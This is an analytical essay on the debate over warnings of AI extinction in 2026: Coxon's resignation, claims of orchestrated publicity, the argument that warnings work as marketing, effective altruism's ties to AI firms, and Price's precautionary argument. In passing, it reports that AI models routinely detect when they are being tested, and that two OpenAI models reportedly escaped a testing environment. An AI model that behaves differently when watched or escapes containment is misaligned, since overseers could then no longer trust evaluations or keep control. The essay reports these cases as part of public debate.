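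His complaint was narrower than many headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

In an interview the next day in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners in its oversight. He also said it was "just a daily fact" of his work that AI models detect when someone is testing them, which makes their good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

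Readers who saw only the posts could easily have thought he had witnessed negligence at Anthropic. His position is consistent if he thinks racing is irresponsible in itself. But the interview makes the accusation clearer and less dramatic, and far fewer people probably saw it.

The posts had more than 115 million views by the time of the interview and 169 million by September 13. X can count the same person more than once, so some reports were wrong to treat these as numbers of people. Even so, the reach was unusually wide. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint about safety, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", drew about a million views in two days.

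Colleagues quickly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed his account of what the builders of AI believe, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called it "broadly accurate". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building. To paddo, this shows that the two men never disagreed about the facts. They did disagree about what to do, since Coxon had quit.

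Politicians responded within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

### Goertzel's account of the resignation

A week after the posts, Goertzel (2026) disputed the common account of Coxon's resignation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He had at first believed that account, in which a programmer became frightened by what he was building. He came to think that Coxon had belonged to an organised ideological movement before he worked at either company, and that the resignation was part of the movement's "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". Goertzel accepts that Coxon is a gifted mathematician and that his fear seems heartfelt.

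In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change how politics works. The college has reportedly taken money from two of effective altruism's main grant funds. According to the Capital Research Center's reading of a foundation's filings, he received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel concedes that the exact amount is "online gossip at this point" because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public, but the scholarship programme certainly existed. Coxon also told *Time* that the group behind *AI 2027* had inspired him and that he hoped to do similar work.

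These ties make it likely that Coxon knew the movement's ideas before he joined OpenAI. Goertzel also believes that Coxon took jobs at AI companies to change them from inside, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours had long advised young people to do, and that he probably timed his resignation for maximum effect. Both claims about motive are inferences. The fact that many people have followed that career advice does not show why Coxon took those jobs, and a scholarship in 2022 is poor evidence of a publicity plan in 2026.

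Coxon's past does affect how much his alarm should count as evidence. If three years inside the laboratories had turned an unworried programmer into a worried one, outsiders could reasonably suspect that he had seen something new. But someone who arrived worried might have issued the same warning whatever he saw, so readers who took Coxon for a convert gave his warning more weight than it deserved. The press did little to correct them. Neither Axios's interview nor Fortune's article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mentioned the fellowship or the scholarship, so the third step of the critics' argument is sound on this point.

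But Coxon's most important claim was that AI researchers fear extinction, and his own history has little bearing on what they believe. His colleagues could confirm or deny the claim, and several confirmed it.

Coxon replied to the suspicion of a stunt by saying that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's value. That detail could be useful for publicity, but leaving was a real sacrifice, because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. He still has a financial interest in the industry through his shares in OpenAI.

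Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet, made a more damaging allegation on September 24, in a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a web forum as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation, but unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY, a public relations firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, was booking his interviews. One source said the firm had also arranged interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

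Anyone whose post suddenly reaches 100 million views might need help with requests from journalists, and a firm that knows the subject would be an obvious choice. But the alleged advance bookings for Soares, if confirmed, would mean that somebody at the firm knew what was coming, and would be the first direct evidence of the orchestration that Goertzel inferred.

Planning publicity for a sincere statement is not manipulative in itself, and companies and charities often do it. But if Coxon was already working with the firm when he said he had no outside help, his denial misled people about something that affected how independent he seemed. So far, that charge rests on anonymous sources.

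### Why this warning spread

Earlier attempts to raise alarm about AI reached few people, which needs explaining if a well-funded network can produce panic when it chooses. Lichtenberg counts at least four notable resignations or collective statements over AI safety between 2023 and Coxon's post. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter came after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. It had many more distinguished names behind it than Coxon's posts did, but it drew less attention.

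Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not a political issue, and his warning had to succeed on its own merits. Opinion on data centres was roughly evenly split until February and March 2026, when a majority came to oppose them. By September, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about higher electricity prices. A resentful public was more willing to believe that AI companies were behaving recklessly. On this account, if the network played a part, it took advantage of anger it had not created.

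Lichtenberg's other explanation is closer to the critics' view. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more people repeat it and it seems more plausible still. In a related process, an information cascade, people see that many others have endorsed a belief and reasonably stop relying on their own judgement. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can start either process.

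A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so neither the 169 million views nor the element of chance in Coxon's success is evidence about whether he is right. But a cascade supports part of the critics' fourth step, because people in a cascade overestimate how many others have reached the same conclusion independently.

Unfamiliar language added to the confusion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that in a laboratory, a 10 per cent chance of extinction can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders are more likely to take it as they would a warning from Boeing's head of safety that one in ten of its next aircraft would crash. Coxon's posts made an internal debate public without the qualifications that the debaters take for granted, which can mislead an audience even when nobody intends it.

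### The administration's attacks

Within a week of Coxon's resignation, the US administration was also claiming that the fear was manufactured. On September 14, President Donald Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". On social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate", his name for the investigations into his 2016 campaign's links with Russia, and to his two impeachments.

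The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the movement and the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks said groups linked to effective altruism were promoting regulation that could hold the country back. In October 2025, he had accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that suited it.

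Trump's comparison implies that his opponents invented the danger to hurt him, but Bostrom described the risk in 2002, and Hinton gave his warning in 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Coxon accused two AI companies, and one of the first senators to express alarm was Cruz, a Republican.

The Pentagon's slogan touches on a real disagreement, since effective altruists give foreigners' wellbeing the same weight as Americans', while the administration puts Americans first. Someone who rejects the movement's view of foreign aid has a reason to prefer the slogan. But the disagreement has little to do with AI catastrophe, in which Americans would die along with everyone else. The slogan also makes it easy to dismiss a warning because of who gives it. Scribner notes that neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist, although *Time* found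 deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders.

The administration's policy argument is stronger than its insults. The administration argues that the movement's approach to AI safety would put the United States at risk of falling behind China, and a country that slows its own companies may lose ground to one that does not. But this is also a warning about a frightening future, open to the same questions about evidence and exaggeration. Coxon told Axios that people in the laboratories sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about China, which helped them justify pushing ahead.

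### The argument from violence

In April 2026 the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was attacked with a firebomb. Such an attack lends weight to a more serious charge against the warnings, which is that if campaigners keep telling the public that a few executives are about to kill everyone, somebody may try to stop those executives by force.

An attacker's reading can show where he got an idea, but it cannot show that the reading made him violent. Millions of people have encountered the same warnings and harmed nobody. Even true statements can provoke violence. If a newspaper reported that a factory had poisoned a river and an enraged reader attacked the owner, few people would conclude that the newspaper should have kept quiet, though they would blame it if it had exaggerated the poisoning or printed the owner's address.

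The same distinction applies to AI. Someone told that extinction is certain unless somebody stops the companies has a stronger apparent excuse for violence than someone told there is a 10 per cent chance of it. Campaigners who overstate their confidence therefore risk other people's safety as well as misleading their audience. The risk is greater when the audience sees no lawful way to help. An AI reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that posts such as Coxon's leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

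Yudkowsky and Soares are a particularly difficult case because the ban they want could involve military attacks by governments. An unstable reader might wonder why private citizens shouldn't use violence themselves. Their own reasoning counts against this. They believe that superintelligence would be fatal whoever built it, so an attack on one executive would leave every other company free to continue. Only an agreement between governments could achieve what they want, and violence by people who claim to share their cause would make such an agreement harder to reach.

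### The charge of authoritarian remedies

In *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, Weiss-Blatt argues that the movement's remedies are more frightening than the danger. She begins with a 2019 talk in which Bostrom asked the audience to imagine inventions as balls that people draw from an urn and cannot put back. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects), but there may be a black one, an invention that destroys the civilisation that makes it.

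One way Bostrom proposed to stop anyone from drawing a black ball is "ubiquitous surveillance". He suggested that people might accept wearing cameras and microphones more readily if the device were called a "freedom tag". Weiss-Blatt presents surveillance as the only real safeguard he offered, but the title of Bostrom's talk refers to four ways of preventing disaster. Bostrom also admitted that mass surveillance and global governance carried "huge problems and risks".

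Her more recent evidence is *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper that MIRI's governance team published in June. It lists 28 ways governments could check compliance if they agreed to halt certain kinds of AI research. These include international search warrants, polygraph tests, sting operations, software that monitors employees, and inspection of what users type into AI systems. Weiss-Blatt predicts that researchers would live under constant suspicion, unsure which experiment was illegal or which colleague was an informant. She adds that politicians such as Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, are turning these ideas into policy.

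A defender can reply that listing possible methods does not mean calling for all of them to be used. Governments already accept intrusive checks on some dangerous technologies, such as international inspections of nuclear sites and chemical plants. Training the most capable AI systems takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could start with those data centres and leave nearly everyone else alone.

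This reply depends on how AI develops. If better methods let people build dangerous systems on a few ordinary computers, inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough. Governments would have to watch the research itself, including the notes, code and conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. Weiss-Blatt's warning is therefore most serious for a permanent ban, because a violator would probably need less computing power as the ban went on.

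MIRI's position is also extreme. Goertzel, a critic of the movement, contrasts the position of MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI, which want to stop AI development indefinitely, with the more common view that developers should slow down and pay for research on controlling AI. Many advocates ask for safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which resemble the rules for medicines and aircraft.

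The phrase "power grab" suggests that the campaigners want these powers for themselves, like the officials in Gorin's example who frighten citizens to strengthen their own position. MIRI's proposals would give the powers to governments. People from the movement might gain influence as advisers, but their own research could also be inspected.

Weiss-Blatt's objection is stronger as a complaint about consent. A short video can tell viewers that superintelligence may kill them and ask them to support a ban without mentioning search warrants or polygraphs. MIRI published its list of such measures openly, but in a technical paper. Viewers might still support a ban if they knew how governments would enforce it, but a campaign that mentions only the danger gives them no chance to weigh the enforcement measures against it.

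## The view that extinction talk serves AI companies and hides present harms

Weiss-Blatt and Sacks accuse campaigners of frightening the public into accepting needless rules. Critics on the left and in AI ethics also distrust warnings of extinction, but they accuse AI companies of using the fear to escape rules that people badly need. They want governments to regulate AI more, starting with biased software, surveillance, weapons, and the treatment of the workers who prepare its data.

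In the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asked why three billionaires would agree that their own products might be too dangerous. She declined to guess whether they meant it, but argued that either way, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, and that it came just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms.

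This argument depends on whether the warnings advertise AI companies' products, steer regulation towards rules that big companies can bear, and draw attention away from present harms. It does not require anyone to be lying.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies talk up future catastrophes instead of casting doubt on present harms. This is unusual behaviour for an industry. When American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss the evidence against smoking, they decided to call for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril adds that even the nuclear industry never tried talking up catastrophe. But if no earlier industry expected to profit from saying that its product might end civilisation, AI executives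 may have some reason other than profit for saying it.

### Warnings as advertising

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses "criti-hype" to mean exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. On this view, a machine capable of wiping out humanity would presumably also be capable of doing a company's accounts. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) goes further and argues that insiders who warn of extinction really mean that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the milder claim that a warning can also serve as a sales pitch, which could happen even if the speaker only wants to warn people.

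Anthropic's stock market listing gives this claim some support. Before ringing the opening bell on November 19, 2026, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company raised a record $81.3 billion. Its investor filing contained apocalyptic warnings, but these are weaker evidence of marketing because American law requires companies to disclose serious risks.

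Warning of extinction is different from advertising a reputation for safety. An airline might advertise its careful maintenance, but not the chance that all its planes will crash. Anthropic benefits from the warning mainly because the warning makes its reputation for safety more valuable. Customers and recruits who fear dangerous AI have a reason to prefer a company that seems careful.

There is little evidence that warnings of extinction attract money by themselves. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, though a few days of share prices are weak evidence. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that the warnings caused this growth and considered ChatGPT's success a simpler explanation. One of the seven authors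 works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk.

Some companies that stand to profit greatly from AI have also avoided the warnings that supposedly help sell it. The chipmaker Nvidia gains from almost any increase in AI spending, yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has played down the danger. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. OpenAI would have had little reason to do this if it regarded such warnings as free advertising.

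Amodei's concern is older than his company. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, links to a record of Amodei discussing the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, when OpenAI did not yet exist and Amodei did not work in technology. Alexander also retells a story from 2017, when Amodei was at OpenAI and hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley. Hedley suggested to executives that AI laboratories could form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money, so Brockman, at least, apparently did not see the warning as a way to attract investors.

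Warnings may still make AI look more powerful, even when the campaigners repeating them have nothing to sell. The critics have not measured this effect.

### Rules that large companies can bear

Regulatory capture happens when companies turn the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Common Dreams' *Don't Fear AI—Fear the CEOs Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes corporate fearmongering as a distraction that helps the industry get favourable regulation.

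Expensive rules can protect the companies that already dominate a market. Suppose every AI developer needed a licence that required $10 million of safety tests. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02 per cent of it on the tests, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million could not pay for them. The large company might welcome the rule because it kept the start-up out.

Altman's conduct in 2023 fits this account fairly well. As The Nation pointed out, he threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union if the EU went ahead with its regulation. Around the same time, he proposed allowing only companies able to invest in safety to develop AI. He was apparently more comfortable with rules that would restrict future competitors than with rules for the products he was already selling.

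The industry's later conduct fits less well with the idea that fear of extinction produces the rules big companies want. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risk that covered only the largest AI models, so most small developers would have escaped its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Industry executives and investors have since spent heavily to defeat politicians who favour such laws.

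Anthropic's record is more mixed. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. But a draft federal bill that leaked from the company in 2026 would have overridden many state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill. He takes the danger from AI very seriously, so he was not objecting to regulation in general.

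The draft suggests another form of capture. A single national law is cheaper to follow than many state laws, and a company that helps write it can make it weaker than the strictest state law. Public fear of catastrophe can help such a bill pass, because politicians want to show that they have acted. This version of the critics' claim is more plausible than the idea that big companies want heavy regulation to crush small ones.

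### Effective altruism's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

If warnings of extinction serve the companies, effective altruists may be helping them, knowingly or not. They certainly helped to build two of them.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Under the agreement, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and helped to oversee its work on safety and governance. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the grant was not an investment and came with no shares. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from influence over a laboratory that might one day matter enormously. But the money was for general support, and OpenAI was then working mostly on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy was therefore funding progress in a technology whose dangers worried it, in the hope of making that progress safer.

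The same page disclosed that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was an adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In 2021 the Amodeis founded Anthropic. Its first funding round raised $124 million, according to EA Forum's *Anthropic*. Jaan Tallinn, who also funds the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next one, which raised $580 million.

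The personal ties have lasted. Karnofsky is now married to Daniela Amodei and works at Anthropic. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Dario Amodei said in 2023 that he was not an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it", and in 2025 Daniela called the term a bit outdated. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, finds this unconvincing because Dario's involvement with GiveWell goes back to its early years.

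The financial ties may soon matter more than ever. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This removes their personal conflict of interest, but charities that expect money from Anthropic shares may still have one, because they have a reason to want the price to rise.

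That conflict is more likely to lead to gentle treatment of Anthropic than to lurid warnings about AI. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer reported her accusation even though Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Elmore's group wants to stop the development that makes Anthropic valuable, so a funder with close ties to the company might well hesitate to support it. A funder could also turn the group down because it disagreed with the group's demands.

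In November 2026 the most public attack on Anthropic came from people who share its fear of extinction. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had earlier funded, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it the day before the company's shares began trading. The signers said Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that can improve itself. They concluded that it was "not a safe AI company".

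More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Nate Soares, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, and leaders of the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. Other signatories were Émile P. Torres, the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible.

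The wording made this coalition possible. The signers accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Readers who want strict laws can take this to mean that the company weakened them, and readers who want hardly any can take it to mean that the company tried to burden its rivals. The organisers meant the first. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports their charge that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The organisers also objected that in February the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development.

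Karnofsky, one of the movement's most influential figures, led the work on the February policy, which others from the movement cite as proof of recklessness. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

In the November statement, people who know Anthropic well say that it uses its reputation for safety to its advantage and lobbies in its own interest. The statement supports the critics' suspicion of the company, but it is also strong evidence against treating everyone who warns of extinction as part of its marketing. No evidence could count against the marketing theory if critics treated condemnation as advertising too, on the grounds that even an accusation of recklessness makes Anthropic's products sound powerful.

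### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Torres offer a deeper explanation of why the people who build advanced AI and the people who fear it so often know and fund each other. They think both groups belong to one intellectual tradition, which they call TESCREAL after the first letters of its parts:

- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to improve their bodies and minds
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds
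- singularitarianism, the belief that superhuman intelligence is coming fairly soon
- rationalism, in the sense of the community around LessWrong
- effective altruism and longtermism

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task, comes from a set of values rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among the people building AGI. In their view, this leads those people to create systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while words such as "safety" help them avoid being held responsible. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which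 Gebru founded, introduces the thesis on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

Gebru and Torres's explanation does not fit well with the claim that the warnings are advertising. They describe people committed to a vision of the future, whereas a cynical executive could talk about extinction without believing it. Some executives may be sincere and others cynical, but evidence for one explanation does not support the other.

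Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the idea of a shared tradition is useful. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Neither man bothers to defend these assumptions, so outsiders can easily miss them. Brennan compares them to the belief in elections and free speech that Republicans and Democrats share.

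Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats shared assumptions as a single ideology, as if anyone who accepted one part accepted the rest. Someone can give to malaria charities and worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. People who never joined any of these movements, such as Geoffrey Hinton, also fear extinction. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is usually about facts. Someone who believes AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

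If Gebru and Torres are right about the eugenic ancestry of these ideas, people have good reason to examine what AI companies mean by "benefiting humanity" and who would be left out. But an idea's history cannot show whether a powerful AI system would escape control. Their proposed remedy, building AI only for defined tasks, would also rule out superintelligence, so it is closer to the campaigners' remedy than the thesis suggests. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

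### Distraction from present harms

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told CNN that companies may get away with "data theft and exploitative practices" for longer if the public and regulators concentrate on "imaginary science fiction scenarios". She was referring to the use of copyrighted work as training data and to the low-paid workers abroad who sort through some of the worst of that data. Undark published a related argument that promising to prevent extinction is cheap, because the promise might produce vague white papers, workshops and donations to laboratories, at a fraction of the cost of reversing the harm AI does to jobs, equality and the environment.

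Distraction can affect individuals or institutions. A person who reads about extinction might stop caring about biased software, though survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi suggest this does not happen. An institution can be distracted even if everyone in it cares about both problems, because a parliament has limited time for debate, a regulator has a limited budget, and a senator's office may employ only one person who understands AI.

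Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument about institutions from newspaper articles and essays. In their version, extinction talk has four effects that distract from the harm AI is doing now. The table gives their reply to each one and a weakness in that reply.

| Alleged effect of extinction talk | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues | Weakness in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hype and investment grow | ChatGPT explains the growth more simply | Warnings could have added to it |
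| Executives dominate policy debates and promote self-regulation | They were already powerful, and many academics and others signed the 2023 extinction statement | A signature does not give an academic an executive's access to ministers |
| Companies turn discussion towards future risks | Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from its AI "unacceptable" | One response to a scandal says little about lobbying |
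| Politicians concentrate on future AI | In 2024 Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk | A few chosen examples cannot establish a trend |

They add that even if all four effects were real, they might not cause much distraction, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. President Biden's order on AI, which the EA-funded RAND Corporation helped to draft, also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as warnings of extinction spread, and groups working on it kept receiving funding. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge is largely unsupported but accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

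This evidence makes a collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely. It does not rule out a smaller loss, because interest in every aspect of AI rose after ChatGPT. Suppose a legislature increased its hearings on AI from 10 a year to 30, and those about discrimination rose from 5 to 8. Discrimination would get more hearings, but its share would fall from half to about a quarter. To tell whether extinction talk was responsible, researchers would need to know what the legislature would have done without it. The evidence also ends in 2024 and includes little about surveillance or war, which are central to Lennard's complaint.

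Kayser-Bril's best evidence comes from Europe. He notes that a 2021 European Commission document on AI risks did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement, then praised voluntary rules that American companies had helped to design. He says she later pushed to water down the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Her language did change, but the Act still became law in 2024, with bans on some uses of AI and strict requirements for its use in areas such as hiring and policing. Lawmakers added duties for the most powerful general models without removing those protections. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, but it cited simpler rules and competitiveness, not the danger of extinction.

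The largest funder of work on AI catastrophe would probably have spent the money on pandemics, animals or global health if it had never heard of AI, so its spending on AI has not necessarily taken money from groups that fight biased software. Expertise inside government is scarcer than money. Donors place specialists in catastrophic risk in congressional offices. These specialists do not prevent anyone from raising other subjects, but a busy office tends to work on the problems people bring to it, and Representative Ted Lieu had noticed how few groups brought up facial recognition.

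## The view that the warnings are legitimate public information

Defenders of the warnings can accept much of what critics say about money and motives and still argue that people have a right to hear about a danger that might kill them, no matter who pays those giving the warning.

### The duty to warn

Suppose someone believes, for reasons they can publish, that a technology may kill a huge number of people. Those people would want to know, because their lives are at stake and they might be able to do something about it, if only by voting. The speaker could be wrong, but nobody can wait for proof of a disaster that happens only once, so a useful warning has to come while the danger is still uncertain. Keeping quiet to avoid alarm would be paternalistic, because it would mean deciding for other people that they cannot handle the information. On this argument, the speaker is entitled to give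 the warning and may even have a duty to.

The argument is most persuasive when the speaker works for an AI company. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Jacob Coxon, publicly put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. According to Lichtenberg, he also said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. If he had told only his colleagues, the public, who would bear the risk, would not have heard his assessment.

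Weiss-Blatt and Torres blame effective altruists for keeping their real priorities out of introductions to the movement. Anyone who objects to that should prefer members who say openly what they fear.

But exaggeration can be paternalistic too. A campaigner who puts the risk at 10 per cent but speaks as if disaster were certain, because the lower figure might not move people, has decided for them how worried to be. The duty to warn is a reason for people to say what they believe and how confident they are, but not to sound more confident than they are.

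### "Big bang, low bar"

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the public should listen to the warnings even if the danger seems unlikely. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as "fearmongering narratives". He is not a neutral observer, since he used to be academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

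Price's rule is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. Price thinks dismissing a real danger from AI would be by far the worse mistake, so people who want to set the subject aside need much stronger evidence than people who want to discuss it.

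Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide to how much risk from AI is acceptable. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. He treats this as the most risk anyone could accept from an AI that threatened the whole species. Even at that level, a one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. Putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand may sound sceptical, but it is 10,000 times Price's limit.

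A rule like this seems to justify any scare if the imagined disaster is big enough, which is the problem of "Pascal's mugging" again. Price calls the objection reasonable but thinks it hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. In other cases, he would rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm.

The point about probabilities is weak by itself, because the people who give the warning usually supply the numbers, and a scaremonger could name a bigger one. The reply therefore depends mostly on expertise. Price cites Stuart Russell, who is certainly a serious scientist, but Price also concedes that there are major figures on both sides. The public can use credentials to rule out fantasists, but not to decide which group of leading scientists to believe.

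The rule is also a better argument for attention than for drastic action. An emergency room can accept false alarms because checking a patient's heart costs little. If the danger from AI were imaginary, a worldwide ban on more powerful systems could lead to many deaths by preventing the development of new medicines. A ban therefore needs stronger evidence than a public debate or a research programme does.

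People who want faster development can use the same rule. They might say that even a small chance of a hostile country gaining control of the most powerful AI is too dangerous to ignore. Because the rule requires only a small chance of disaster, it justifies discussing both dangers, but people still have to compare how likely they are.

### Earlier warnings

Price's main example of an ignored warning is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew. The O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, had failed because of the cold. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rockets, had warned his managers months earlier of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and his colleagues spent hours arguing for a delay. Their managers agreed at first, but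 after a NASA official said he was "appalled", they overruled the engineers.

Boisjoly's warning was frightening but fair. He identified a particular part and the conditions in which it would fail, had supporting data, and asked for little more than a delay. Price admits that AI is different, because Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system they worried about, while nobody has yet built the machine that AI researchers fear. People also remember *Challenger* because the engineers were right, so the case is weak evidence of how often such warnings come true.

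President Donald Trump points instead to a warning he says failed. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him telling reporters in September, "You're all supposed to be dead now, because of global warming." Mainstream climate scientists never predicted that. Failed predictions are a good reason to ask for evidence, but every past warning of human extinction must look like a false alarm, because nobody would be alive to remember one that came true.

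Nuclear winter is a closer comparison with AI, since nobody could safely test that prediction either. In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan told readers of the magazine *Parade* that after a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and freeze much of the Earth. *Science* published the calculations nearly two months later. By 1986 other scientists had found a milder effect, which they called "nuclear autumn", although some later models again produced severe cooling. Sagan and his colleagues treated the public fairly by describing a physical process and publishing calculations that others could correct, but it was less fair to give millions of readers a vivid picture before most scientists could examine the work.

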